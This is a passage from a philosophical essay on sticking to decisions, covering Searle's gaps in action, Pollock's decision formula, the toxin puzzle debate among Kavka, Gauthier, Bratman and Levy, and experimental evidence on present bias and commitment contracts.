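John Searle thinks a person can fail at any stage. His book *Rationality in Action* attacks what he calls the classical model of rationality, which he defines by six assumptions, listed in Tuomela's (2002) review. The two most relevant here are that beliefs and desires cause rational actions, and that weakness of will arises only when something is wrong with the psychological states leading up to the act. The other four are that rationality consists of obeying special rules, that it is a separate faculty, that a person's basic ends are not subject to rational constraints, and that her basic desires must be consistent.

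Searle (2010), in *Consciousness and The Problem of Free Will*, argues against this model by describing three gaps in the experience of acting. The first is between reasons and decision. When he chose which presidential candidate to vote for, he didn't feel that his reasons forced the choice on him. The second is between deciding and starting, since a person who has decided to do something still has to do it. The third is between starting and finishing. Someone who has started learning French or swimming the English Channel still has to make "a continuous effort to reach the completion". Searle regards all three as parts of one gap that runs through voluntary action. At each stage, people normally feel that what came before doesn't settle what they do next, though addiction or obsession can make it feel settled.

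The third gap bears most directly on sticking to a decision. A swimmer halfway across the Channel has decided and begun, but she can still stop. McClennen and Bratman ask whether her earlier decision makes it rational to go on. Searle argues that she could be sure it is rational, and want to reach France, and still have to keep herself swimming. He therefore finds nothing mysterious about weakness of will, which he calls "as common as wine in France" (quoted by Douglass in another review of *Rationality in Action*).

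In *Rationality in action* (2001), a symposium by Searle, Smith and colleagues, Leo Zaibert objects that Searle's treatment of the gap is obscure, particularly in connection with "recognitional rationality". A pedestrian who jumps out of the way of an oncoming car seems perfectly rational, although she may have no sense that she could have done anything else. Yet Searle holds that people act irrationally where there is no gap. Douglass doubts that anyone experiences the gap. People never experience causes as sufficient, so it is unclear how they could experience them as insufficient. They may notice only that they now have to decide, or some nervousness about it.

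Searle also ties the gap to free will, which he thinks requires that earlier causes leave the act open. He admits that, from what scientists now know, determinism seems overwhelmingly likely. Mele, in a review of *Freedom and Neurobiology*, complains that Searle excludes by definition the view that free will and determinism are compatible. But the point about persistence doesn't depend on this dispute. Tuomela thinks that in a successful action the agent's motives can be a sufficient cause, yet he accepts that things may go wrong at any point between intention and result, so the agent has to keep monitoring what she is doing.

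The gap doesn't explain why one swimmer finishes and another gives up, since both face it. Searle answers that reasons can explain an act without being sufficient causes of it, because a self acts on them. On this view, the first swimmer went on because she acted on her wish to reach France, and the second stopped because she acted on her wish to be warm. This doesn't explain why they acted on different wishes, or what the second swimmer could do to be more like the first.

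Tuomela thinks Searle's target is a straw man and that no current philosopher holds all six assumptions. The rational-choice model, at least as a standard, needs no assumption about what causes actions. A defender of the model can accept all three gaps and add that a swimmer who stops while preferring to go on is irrational. The defender will find it harder to account for the choice she made on the beach, when "swim the Channel" was one of her options even though she might not have been able to do it.

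### Choosing what one may fail to do

Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, argues that decision theory leads to bad choices when people may be unable to do what they choose. Suppose a man would enjoy going to the cinema more than reading at home. He can get there only by bus, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the drivers are on strike. The expected value of going to the cinema is an average over what might happen *if he goes*, so the strike doesn't affect it. According to the theory, he should therefore choose the cinema, however likely he is to be stranded at the bus stop. Pollock blames the assumption that people can perform whatever act they choose, which he calls "action omnipotence".

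One remedy is to apply the theory only to acts that cannot fail, but Pollock doubts that there are any. Even wiggling a finger can fail if the finger is paralysed. Another remedy is to apply the theory to decisions, which might seem less likely to fail. Hedden holds that a person's options are just the decisions she can make. Pollock objects to this approach because a decision can have effects that are irrelevant to the act. For example, his wife might be angry if he decided to run for Congress but excited about it once he was running.

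Trying is a better candidate, but people can't always try. If someone throws a wooden block into an incinerator in front of you and then asks you to paint it red, nothing you could do would count as trying. Whether you can try depends on what you believe, so you couldn't try even if the incinerator was a trick and the block was safe.

Pollock builds his repair by correcting simpler formulas.

1. Multiplying an act's value by the chance of success leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Someone who tries to shift a boulder with a pry bar may hurt his back whether or not it moves. So the agent should look at the expected value of *trying*.
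2. She may not get the chance to try. A general who plans an air attack may lose the plane first. So the chance of being able to try must count too.
3. That chance should reduce only what the act would add. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Act A would bring another $10, but you have only a 50 per cent chance of being able to try it. Act B would certainly bring another $1. Discounting the totals gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 11, which is the wrong way round. Discounting the additions gives 5 and 1.
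4. The comparison must assume that she can try. Only someone who has won a $20 bill in a lottery can turn that bill around in her hand, but turning it adds nothing to the $20 she already has.

If *V* is expected value and "none" means doing none of the acts under consideration, the result is

value of choosing A = P(can try A) × [*V*(try A) − *V*(none, given that she can try A)].

Pollock shows that the formula has a simple meaning. He thinks that to choose an act is to adopt a conditional policy of attempting it if one gets the chance. The formula ranks acts in the same order as the expected values of these policies. Let *q* be the probability that the agent can try. If she can, she gets the value of trying, and otherwise she does none of the acts. If she had planned to do none of them, she would be in the same position whenever she couldn't try. The policy therefore makes a difference only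 when she can, and the expected difference is *q* times the expression in square brackets.

For example, a student can enrol for a demanding degree, worth 100 to her if she finishes it, or take an easy course worth 60, which she is certain to finish. Doing neither is worth 0. She can certainly start the degree, but she has only a 40 per cent chance of finishing. If an abandoned degree is worth *a*, trying for the degree is worth

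0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × *a* = 40 + 0.6*a*.

| What she has if she abandons the degree | *a* | Value of trying for the degree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts and nothing else | −20 | 28 | Easy course |
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | Easy course |
| Credits that employers value | 50 | 70 | Degree |

The two choices are equally good when *a* is 33⅓. Someone who compared only the completed courses would always choose the degree, because 100 is more than 60.

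Now suppose that an abandoned degree is worth 50, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the university will cancel the programme before it starts. Choosing the degree is then worth 0.8 × 70, or 56, so she should take the easy course, which is worth 60. If she can still join the easy course after a cancellation, a policy of taking the degree if it runs and the easy course otherwise is worth 56 + 0.2 × 60, or 68.

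A defender of the model can accept this repair. Pollock notes that practical decision analysts already restate such problems as choices about what to try, and his formula keeps the rule of choosing the best option once conditional policies count as options. But the source of the student's 40 per cent matters. Illness or a cancelled grant could make her unable to finish, or she might stop going to lectures she could have attended.

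In Pollock's example of this second kind, he decides to go to the grocery store this afternoon, lets one task after another distract him, and never goes, although he never changed his mind. He says the chance of this happening doesn't seem relevant to whether he should go. His formula gives the same result, since he could have tried and would have succeeded. The student's case is less clear. If "trying for the degree" means enrolling and seeing what happens, her likely laziness counts and trying is worth 40 + 0.6*a*. If it means working at the degree until the end, a student who skips her lectures has stopped trying, and the formula leaves out that possibility. Pollock's repair therefore doesn't settle whether she should treat her own future laziness like a bus strike.

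### Professor Procrastinate

Professor Procrastinate has been asked to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. Nothing would prevent him from writing it, but if he accepts, he never will. If he declines, the editor will find someone less expert who will finish. Suppose his review would be worth 100, the other reviewer's 60, and no review 0.

Possibilists think that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action available to him. Actualists think that he should decline, because they compare what would actually happen, which is 0 if he accepts and 60 if he declines. Sophisticated choice gives the same answer as actualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a similar case, in which someone is invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing would be to go and be pleasant, but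 this guest would freely choose to get drunk and ruin the day. Philosophers usually debate such cases as questions about moral obligation, but the same issue arises when only the agent's own interests are at stake.

A drawback of possibilism is that a professor who follows its advice to accept the review will bring about the worst result. Timmerman and Cohen discuss the usual complaint about actualism, that it lets people avoid obligations. Under actualism, the professor escapes the duty to accept the review just because he would neglect it, while a more conscientious colleague with the same expertise would have to accept.

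Several philosophers have proposed intermediate positions. According to securitism, which Portmore defends, what the professor ought to do depends on what he could secure by what he intends now. If a firm resolution today would lead him to write the review, he should make it and accept, but if he would put off writing whatever he resolved, he should decline. Hybridists, including Timmerman and Cohen, use two senses of "ought". They hold that the professor has a moral obligation to accept and write, but that in practice he ought to decline. A further proposal, *Probabilism*, is for people who think that free action requires an open future, so that there may be no settled fact about what he would do.

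Securitism seems the best guide for the professor when he answers the editor, because it gives a resolution credit for whatever it will achieve. But he still has to judge whether his resolution would last until he had written the review, and he could treat this as a prediction or as a decision. The editor can only predict, so if she knows his record she should send the book elsewhere. The professor can also write the review, so if a colleague tells him that he won't, he can prove her wrong. It would be odd for him to give her forecast as his reason for not writing it.

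### Believing that one will succeed

Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, builds a dilemma from this difference. A woman decides to give up smoking and throws away her cigarettes. She has read in a medical journal that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they quit for good. She has no reason to think that she is unusual. Marušić points out that two plausible principles now conflict:

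- If the evidence shows that something is likely to be false, one shouldn't believe it.
- A decision is serious only if one believes that one will do what one is deciding to do.

If she believes that she will never smoke again, her belief goes against the evidence, and her doctor, who has the same evidence, shouldn't share it. If she doesn't believe it, she can't sincerely tell her family that she won't smoke again. She would have to say that she has decided to quit but will probably fail, which hardly sounds like a decision. Someone who knows the divorce rate and promises to stay with a spouse for life has the same difficulty.

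Marušić gives up the first principle for such cases. He thinks that when an act is up to us, practical reasoning sets the standard for our beliefs about whether we will do it. If it is rational for the smoker to decide to quit, it is rational for her to believe that she will. This doesn't apply to things she can't do, because they aren't up to her. But in the 3:16 AM interview *Evidence, Agency and Bad Faith*, he argues that an act may be extremely difficult and still be entirely up to us. He says temptation works "through our agency, rather than around it", so a smoker who gives in does so freely.

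He is right that she can't treat her next cigarette as something that will just happen to her. When a friend offers her one, the statistics on relapse give her no reason to take it. But she may not need to believe that she will succeed. She might decide seriously while only hoping to succeed, and that hope could be enough for her to book a table in the non-smoking section. She would also still be free to guard against failure, for example by asking her friends not to offer her cigarettes. If she were certain that she would never smoke again, she would have little reason to ask them.

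The condition that the decision must be rational also makes the forecast relevant again. A failed attempt to quit does the smoker little harm, so she can sensibly decide to quit even if she will probably fail. For the student, an abandoned degree may mean debts. If she counts on finishing, she compares 100 with 60 and enrols. If she relies on her 40 per cent chance of finishing, and an abandoned degree would be worth nothing to her, she compares 40 with 60 and takes the easy course. She has to choose between these comparisons to find out whether enrolling is rational, and so whether she may believe that she will finish. When failure is expensive, she would be reckless to ignore her record.

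### Grit

The smoker can be sure that she is able not to smoke, but people who attempt something harder often don't know whether they can do it. The philosophers Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul discuss such people in their work on grit, the capacity to persevere with long and difficult goals. They argue that people often give up because they lose confidence that further effort will bring success, and that setbacks such as rejection or injury are real evidence that it won't. Besides willpower, a gritty person therefore needs to respond to this evidence without giving up too soon.

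Suppose a novelist thinks there is an even chance that her manuscript is good enough to publish. If it is, each publisher has a 20 per cent chance of accepting it, and if it isn't, none will. After ten rejections, the probability that it is good enough has fallen to about 10 per cent, so her next submission has roughly a 2 per cent chance. If publication is worth 100 times the trouble of a submission to her, she should still send it out. By the same calculation, she should stop after fourteen rejections. Up to that point, persisting is rational under the rational-choice model, and she doesn't have to believe anything against the evidence.

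In practice she won't know how often publishers accept good manuscripts. If the figure is 10 per cent instead of 20, ten rejections leave a 26 per cent probability that hers is good enough. What she knows may be consistent with either acceptance rate. Morton and Paul think evidence often supports more than one estimate in this way, and that a person with a long project can reasonably require more evidence before she loses confidence. They also think she must still take the evidence into account, and that how much grit is rational depends partly on the circumstances she usually faces. Someone who can't afford another unpaid year has good reason to take rejections more seriously.

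The novelist may also doubt that she will keep writing. On Marušić's view, if it is rational for her to decide to write her next book, she could believe that she will finish it, because finishing it is up to her. She couldn't believe on the same grounds that a publisher will accept it.

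## The toxin puzzle as a test of these views

Deciding to drink what is in a glass is normally easy, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes an offer that makes it difficult. Defenders of persistence disagree about the offer because forming the intention to drink brings a large benefit, while drinking brings only harm.

### The billionaire's offer

A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. After receiving the money, she can keep it even if she changes her mind and doesn't drink the toxin.

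Her first idea is to intend tonight to drink and then change her mind after midnight, but someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink and at most intends to intend to. She then thinks of binding herself by arranging that, if she doesn't drink, all her assets will go to the political party she likes least or a hitman will kill her. The contract rules out such incentives, along with tricks such as having a hypnotist implant the intention or arranging to forget the facts.

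Kavka thinks intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If they were commands to oneself, the agent would only have to watch the clock and give the command at midnight. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she will have no reason to drink it, since by the afternoon nothing she does can affect the money. So she can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In Kavka's view, reasons for acting limit what people can intend, much as evidence limits what they can believe.

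Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, treat forming the intention as a move in a decision tree.

```
tonight --- don't intend ---------------------- no money, no illness
        \-- intend --- tomorrow --- drink ----- $1 million, a day's illness
                                \-- refuse ---- $1 million, no illness
```

No plan for this tree can meet two requirements that both seem reasonable. The first is that a plan should be consistent, so if it includes forming the intention to drink, it should also include drinking. The second is that a plan should aim at the outcome the agent ranks highest, which here is forming the intention and then refusing to drink. Van Hees and Roy prove that, with suitable payoffs, the same conflict can arise wherever an agent can choose to form an intention and later choose to do something else.

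### Who drinks

The tree has the same shape as the one for the coffee break, and a sophisticated agent reasons about it the same way. She sees that she would refuse the toxin tomorrow, so she can't intend to drink it, and she gets nothing. Precommitment would help her, but the contract forbids it. A naive chooser might do best, since she could intend to drink, collect the money and then change her mind.

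Someone who took pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself could also win, though Kavka stipulates that the woman isn't like this. Such a person would drink because she preferred to keep her promise, so she would pose no problem for the rational-choice model.

Gauthier and McClennen think the woman should form the intention and then drink. She would rather have a million dollars and a day's illness than neither, and she will still prefer this tomorrow afternoon. By being resolute, she therefore gets a result she prefers, at every moment, to what the sophisticated agent gets. Drinking also passes Gauthier's test, because it leaves her better off than if she had never formed the intention.

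Gauthier also compares deciding to drink the toxin with being forced to drink it. Suppose the billionaire would accept a binding device after all. The agent could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth, and a time lock would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with that night, and the illness, for a million dollars. If so, it must be even better to decide to drink and avoid the night on the couch. A critic can agree that deciding to drink would be best, if the agent could do it, and still think it mad to drink. Gauthier replies that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

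This reply is convincing about midnight but less so about the following afternoon. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that on Gauthier's theory the intention loses its justification too soon. Once it has influenced other people, the same reasoning that led the agent to form it should lead her to replace it with an intention to do whatever is best from then on. Gauthier suggested to him that an agent whose commitments lapsed like this wouldn't be deliberating in the most beneficial way, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that Gauthier's account of rational deliberation prevents the lapse. He thinks the agent must change her aims so that she cares more about keeping her commitment than about what she originally wanted. If the woman managed that, she would be like the proud promise-keeper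 and would no longer be drinking against her preference.

### Why Bratman would refuse

Alberts writes in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman thinks theories of resolution leave people too little room to act on a new ranking of their options, and that sophistication can't explain why someone should sometimes stick to her intention despite her current ranking. His no-regret condition avoids both problems. He combines it with what he calls the linking principle, given in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes as the rule that one shouldn't form an intention that one now believes one should rationally revise when the time comes. The woman would regret drinking the toxin and would be glad to have refused, so she should expect to revise the intention and can't rationally form it tonight.

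Gauthier and Bratman judge the result of following through against different alternatives.

| Case | She keeps to her intention | She never formed it | She drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee break | One episode, work finished | A boring break, work finished | Two episodes, work unfinished |
| Toxin | $1 million, a day's illness | No money, no illness | $1 million, no illness |

Gauthier asks whether keeping to the intention is better than never having formed it, and in both cases it is. Bratman asks whether, at the end of the plan, the agent will be glad she kept to the intention rather than dropping it. The viewer will be glad, because stopping let her finish her work. The woman will not be glad she drank the toxin, because she got the million for the intention alone and drinking only made her ill.

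The two cases also differ in that the viewer's ranking shifts at *t2* and then shifts back, while the woman would rather have the money without the illness at midnight, in the afternoon and the day after. This is why Bratman treats them differently. If someone's ranking is transitive and never changes, and nothing surprises her, she won't later regret having done what she preferred. The no-regret condition can therefore support acting against a preference only if the agent will rank things differently by the end of the plan. Suppose the toxin would also cure the woman's chronic backache, and she cares more about the cure than about a day's illness, except for a few minutes when the smell of the vial disgusts her. Bratman's condition would then support drinking, whether or not anyone had paid her to intend it.

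### Threats that fail

Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. In another of his stories, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane to the public road. One proposes to stop helping, because he knows the other needs the lane and would maintain it alone. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he stops, but he stops anyway. Carrying out the threat would leave them both without a usable lane. She would rather maintain it alone, as she would be doing if she had never made the threat. Her threat therefore fails Gauthier's test, and she should go on repairing the lane. Since she could have worked this out beforehand, she could never have made the threat sincerely.

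Gauthier treats assurances differently from threats because someone who promises to return a favour has to do so only if the promise has worked, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it has failed, and by then she knows that making it left her worse off. Gauthier had previously defended nuclear deterrence, but he withdrew that defence when he adopted the test. MacIntosh points out the odd consequence that a leader who wants above all to minimise harm may be unable to deter an attack, because she can't sincerely intend to retaliate when retaliating would only add to the harm.

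Gauthier's allowance for general policies also covers threats, so a firm with a policy of retaliating against price-cutters may be rational to retaliate even when doing so loses money. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, where failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues against the idea that past gains can justify present losses. He criticizes a version of Gauthier's view on which people should act on a disposition if they still have reason to think that acquiring it made their lives go better. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom has trained himself to ignore threats so that the other can't enslave him. The other now threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so he would lose only the coconut by giving in. But he would have died long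 ago without the disposition, so acquiring it did make his life go better. On this version of Gauthier's view, he should therefore refuse and be blown up.

The woman who drinks also accepts an avoidable harm because of a benefit she already has, though her harm is much smaller. Gauthier could say that people should act on a disposition only while having it is still useful. Under that rule, the man could hand over the coconut, but the woman should also refuse to drink, because her intention has done all the good it can by the time she has to drink. Parfit similarly points out that being trustworthy about promises helps people while they are negotiating an agreement, but often no longer helps them when they have to keep it.

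### From the intention to the act

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, accepts that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, because forming the intention earns a million dollars, but denies that this makes drinking it rational.

One might argue that in forming the intention the woman made herself a promise that she ought to keep. Levy replies that she made any such promise purely for her own gain, which she has already received. If it obliges her to do anything, it obliges her to serve her own interests, which now favour not drinking the toxin.

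Levy thinks Gauthier has a better argument, which compares whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking is better for the agent than doing neither, and nobody can plan to intend to drink and then refuse. Levy accepts this but argues that a rational course can contain an irrational act. He points out that the course is rational because it has a better result than the alternative course. By the same standard, he argues, drinking is rational only if it has a better result than refusing, which it doesn't.

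In a similar example from Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and therefore immune to threats. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts he irrationally burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

Levy shows that Gauthier hasn't proved his case, but not that Gauthier is wrong. Levy's appeal to parity assumes that each act should be judged by its own results from then on. That amounts to separability, which Gauthier rejects. Parfit's madman isn't a close parallel either, since burning the manuscripts was never part of his plan, whereas the woman has to plan to drink. Levy argues more convincingly that Gauthier can't defend his principle by pointing out that believing it is beneficial.

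### Why most people cannot form the intention

Even if drinking the toxin is irrational, it isn't obvious why the woman can't intend to do it. People often intend to do things they consider irrational. An ex-smoker may decide to buy cigarettes while thinking it's a mistake.

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes a man, Ted, who can win the money. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin near him, by trickery if necessary. Ted will drink the billionaire's toxin anyway, so he loses nothing by intending to. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, and he will have no reason to abandon this one. He can therefore intend to drink, although he knows that he will have no reason to drink. Mele concludes that other people can't form the intention because they are convinced that they won't even try to drink.

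Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, looks for the source of that conviction. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, the states of mind that move someone to act and so explain the act. The ex-smoker's craving gives her a motivating reason to buy cigarettes, even if nothing justifies buying them. Rudy-Hiller proposes that people can't form an intention by deliberating if they believe they will have no motivating reason that could explain the act. The woman expects that nothing will move her to drink tomorrow afternoon. Ted expects his intention itself to move him, because he will have no reason to revoke it.

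This explains why the ex-smoker can form a foolish intention so easily while the woman can't form a profitable one. It doesn't settle whether she should drink, and Rudy-Hiller doesn't offer it for that purpose. He allows that ordinary people sometimes do something merely because they formed an intention to do it. The woman can't count on this because she expects to treat the illness as a good reason to change her mind. A convinced follower of Gauthier would expect to stand by her intention, so she could form it and collect the million. Most people can't form the intention, but that may only reflect what they already believe about rational action, so it isn't evidence against Gauthier.

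### Refusing the toxin and resisting temptation

Anyone who thinks the woman should not drink the toxin has to give up one of the main arguments for resoluteness. McClennen recommends stopping after one episode because the resolute viewer does better than the sophisticated one by her own ranking at every moment. A resolute woman who drinks the toxin does too, so if drinking is still irrational, doing better in this way isn't enough to make an act rational. This also weakens the complaint that sophisticated choice is wasteful, because a sophisticated agent who doesn't get the million may not have made a mistake.

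The viewer may still have good reason to stop, because she will regret going on and her ranking at *t2* may misrepresent what she really wants. Neither consideration gives the woman a reason to drink the toxin, so a person can consistently refuse it and resist temptation. But anyone who defends resisting on these grounds has to explain why the viewer's ranking at *t2* should count for less than her rankings before and after. McClennen hoped to avoid that question by finding an outcome that was better by all three rankings.

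If it is rational to refuse the toxin, that is a bigger problem for the case for paying for the painting. Like the woman, the buyer gained by intending to do something that would leave him worse off, and he can keep the gain without doing it. Many people who would refuse the toxin will still think that he should pay. But his payment benefits the seller, who let him take the painting because she trusted him. If that is why he should pay, his reason is moral. He has no more self-interested reason to pay than the woman has to drink.

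## What human behaviour shows about failures to persist

Researchers have recorded what people do after planning to save, exercise, stop smoking or get through tedious work. The results bear mainly on how well the rational-choice model describes behaviour, but also on why people abandon plans. Someone who abandons a plan may have come to prefer something else, misjudged herself from the start, or never got round to acting.

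### Choices that change as the date approaches

Strotz had only informal evidence that people overvalue the near future. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, offered 36 people choices between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. As the delays to both rewards shrank, 34 of the 36 switched from the larger reward to the smaller, which an exponential discounter would never do.

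This kind of reversal is strong evidence against exponential discounting, but it doesn't show that anyone has abandoned a plan. Suppose a woman prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow because her rent is due, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If no rent is due a month from now, she may still prefer to wait for the $110 when the day comes. To observe someone abandoning a plan, an experimenter has to ask the same person about the same dates twice, once in advance and once when the earlier date arrives.

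Choices between sums of money are also an awkward measure of impatience. A person with savings can choose the larger, later sum and spend her savings in the meantime, so her choice may depend more on interest rates than on her impatience. She may also take the early payment because she doubts that the experimenter will send the later one.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by asking people to schedule work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment that paid $100 at the end. The tasks were copying a line of blurred Greek letters and completing four rows of Tetris, and each took just under a minute. In week 1, participants divided up to 50 tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at exchange rates where each task done in week 2 replaced between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same choices again, without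 seeing their earlier answers. A random draw then picked one choice from the two weeks, and participants had to do the work it specified.

The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they chose a week ahead, but 24.1 when they chose on the day. Augenblick and colleagues estimate β, the weight on everything after the present, at 0.89 for this work. For cash, which participants received on the spot if they chose immediate payment, β was between 0.97 and 0.99. A person's present bias about money was almost unrelated to their present bias about work.

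Time pressure and unfamiliarity with the work probably do not explain the shift. Participants made their second choices about eight hours before the deadline on average, and in both weeks they did ten tasks of each kind before choosing. But people willing to work for weeks to earn $100 in the seventh week may be unusually patient, and participants varied widely. By the estimates for individuals, 56 per cent were present-biased about work, while 29 per cent showed the opposite tendency, doing more on the day than they had planned.

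The gap between money and other rewards also appears in the wider literature. Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and puts β at 0.94 for money, after a correction for selective reporting, and at 0.75 for other rewards. The bias for effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for rewards such as food. Imai, Rutter and Camerer's earlier *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021) reviews 220 estimates. In that review, the difference between monetary and other rewards weakened after a correction for selective reporting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

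A person with the average bias for money, a β of 0.94, would choose $110 tomorrow over $100 now, because the $110 is worth about $103 to him today. With a β of 0.75, he would take the $100.

Poorer people may show present bias for money as well as food. Cheung, Tymula and Wang also ran an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students and found strong present bias for both. When students chose on the day, they took 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food at the earlier date than when they chose in advance. Cheung and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found little bias for money because their better-off participants had no serious self-control problems. Another possibility is that people with no savings have to spend money when they get it, so for them choosing when to be paid is close to choosing when to eat.

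A recent experiment suggests that the usual methods understate present bias. In *Working Over Time*, for example, each choice made in week 2 had only a 9 per cent chance of taking effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and then just before starting, and included a decision that was certain to take effect. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain. A viewer deciding whether to play a second episode also faces a certain consequence, since nothing will cancel the episode if she presses the button.

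### What people reveal by binding themselves

Someone who accepts a contract that can only cost her money or remove options seems to expect that she would otherwise fail to stick to her decision. Economists have often treated demand for such contracts as evidence that people foresee their own changes of mind.

*Working Over Time* supports this inference. In week 4, participants could choose whether a random draw would favour the schedule they made in advance or the one they made on the day. When the choice was free, 59 per cent favoured the earlier schedule. These people had previously cut 3.6 tasks from their workload on the day, while the others had cut only 0.9, so the people who needed the commitment were more likely to want it. Hardly any of them would pay even 25 cents for it, but only about three minutes of work were at stake.

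Like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, a person may also want a commitment that she doesn't strictly need. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports that Séverine Toussaert classed between 23 and 36 per cent of participants in a laboratory experiment as people of this kind, who behave consistently but find resisting temptation a strain. Wanting a commitment therefore doesn't prove that a person expects to give in.

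Two trials in the Philippines made commitment devices popular among economists, and John summarises both. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered bank clients an account that stayed locked until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account raised savings by 81 per cent on average. But half of those who opened one never made another deposit, and of 62 clients who set a target amount, six reached it within a year. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers an account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points. Since only 11 per cent accepted it, the effect on those who did may have been around 27 points. But 66 per cent of those who accepted failed the test and lost their money.

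John's own trial, also in the Philippines, involved 913 people in low-income areas. John's team offered everyone it could reach again an ordinary savings account and help with a savings plan. A randomly chosen half could also sign up for an account that required regular deposits, with a penalty for falling three deposits behind. Clients set the penalty themselves, above a minimum, and it went to charity. By the date they were saving for, people offered this account had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than the control group, which averaged 27. But 55 per cent of the 114 people who accepted the offer defaulted, typically losing about a day's wages.

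Bad luck doesn't explain most of the defaults. About 3 per cent of people had an emergency in any given week, so emergencies would have spread the defaults over the whole savings period, but 35 of the 63 defaulters never made a deposit after the opening one. John also found that 80 per cent of clients chose the smallest penalty allowed, and suggests that many of them knew they needed help but underestimated how much.

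Another of John's findings fits this explanation. Among people whose choices showed present bias, those who described themselves as more strongly tempted were less likely to open the account. Someone who knows that a small penalty won't change her behaviour has good reason not to risk incurring it. But the measure is rough, because it relies on choices about money, in which more than a third of participants always took the earlier sum, and on a question about how quickly they would use ten free restaurant meals.

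Failure is common with other commitment contracts too, as these figures from John's review of the literature show.

| Contract | Test of success | Share of takers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account (2006) | Reach the target amount within a year | 10% |
| Savings account with required deposits (John's trial) | Complete the plan | 45% |
| Deposit lost if still smoking | Pass a nicotine test after six months | 34% |
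| Bet on losing weight | Win the bet | 20% |
| Pledge to keep going to the gym | Never let 14 days pass without a visit | 63% |
| Payment that depends on sobriety | Pass a blood alcohol test | 63% |

John warns against treating every failure as harmful, since a smoker who fails the test may have smoked less while trying. But a person who loses her deposit and changes nothing would have been better off refusing the contract.

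### Contracts to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, doubt that choosing a commitment contract is good evidence of self-knowledge. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would get only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, yet 49 per cent chose it. The share was 64 per cent when the threshold was 8 visits and 32 per cent when it was 16. The 12-visit contract raised attendance by an average of 3.5 visits among members randomly assigned to it.

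Carrera and colleagues then offered the same people $80 if they came *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the threshold, and about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. Nobody can need both as a defence against temptation. The researchers attribute much of the take-up to errors in judging what the contracts were worth, and perhaps to a readiness to say yes to whatever was offered. Only 3.5 per cent of participants failed an attention test, so few were careless.

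Errors of this kind raise take-up even if people who want the contract and people who don't are equally likely to make them. Suppose that 5 per cent of people want a contract and that one person in ten in each group picks the wrong option. Then 4.5 per cent choose it correctly and 9.5 per cent choose it in error, so 14 per cent sign up. An observer who assumed that everyone who signed wanted to be bound would estimate nearly three times the true number.

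Making people more aware of their habits didn't increase demand for commitment contracts either. In the later rounds of the experiment, some members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had been too optimistic. Their forecasts became more realistic, and fewer of them took contracts to exercise more. Self-awareness can make a contract less appealing, because work may run late or a child may fall ill, and a member who knows she is easily put off will see a greater risk of losing the $80. Carrera and colleagues show that when such obstacles are even moderately likely, a well-informed person with a present bias will often refuse a contract.

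Carrera and colleagues found better evidence of self-knowledge in what people would pay for ordinary incentives. Offered $1 per visit, members expected to make about 13 visits and earn $13, yet they valued the offer at $18.30. The difference suggests that they wanted an incentive to go. On a cautious estimate, they would pay $1.78 for each additional visit they made in future. But they overestimated how often they would go without an incentive, expecting 11.5 visits when people who had none made only 7.2. The researchers estimate that the average member had a β of 0.55 and believed it to be 0.84. Members who hadn't received the information foresaw about 30 per cent of their bias, and those who had foresaw about half.

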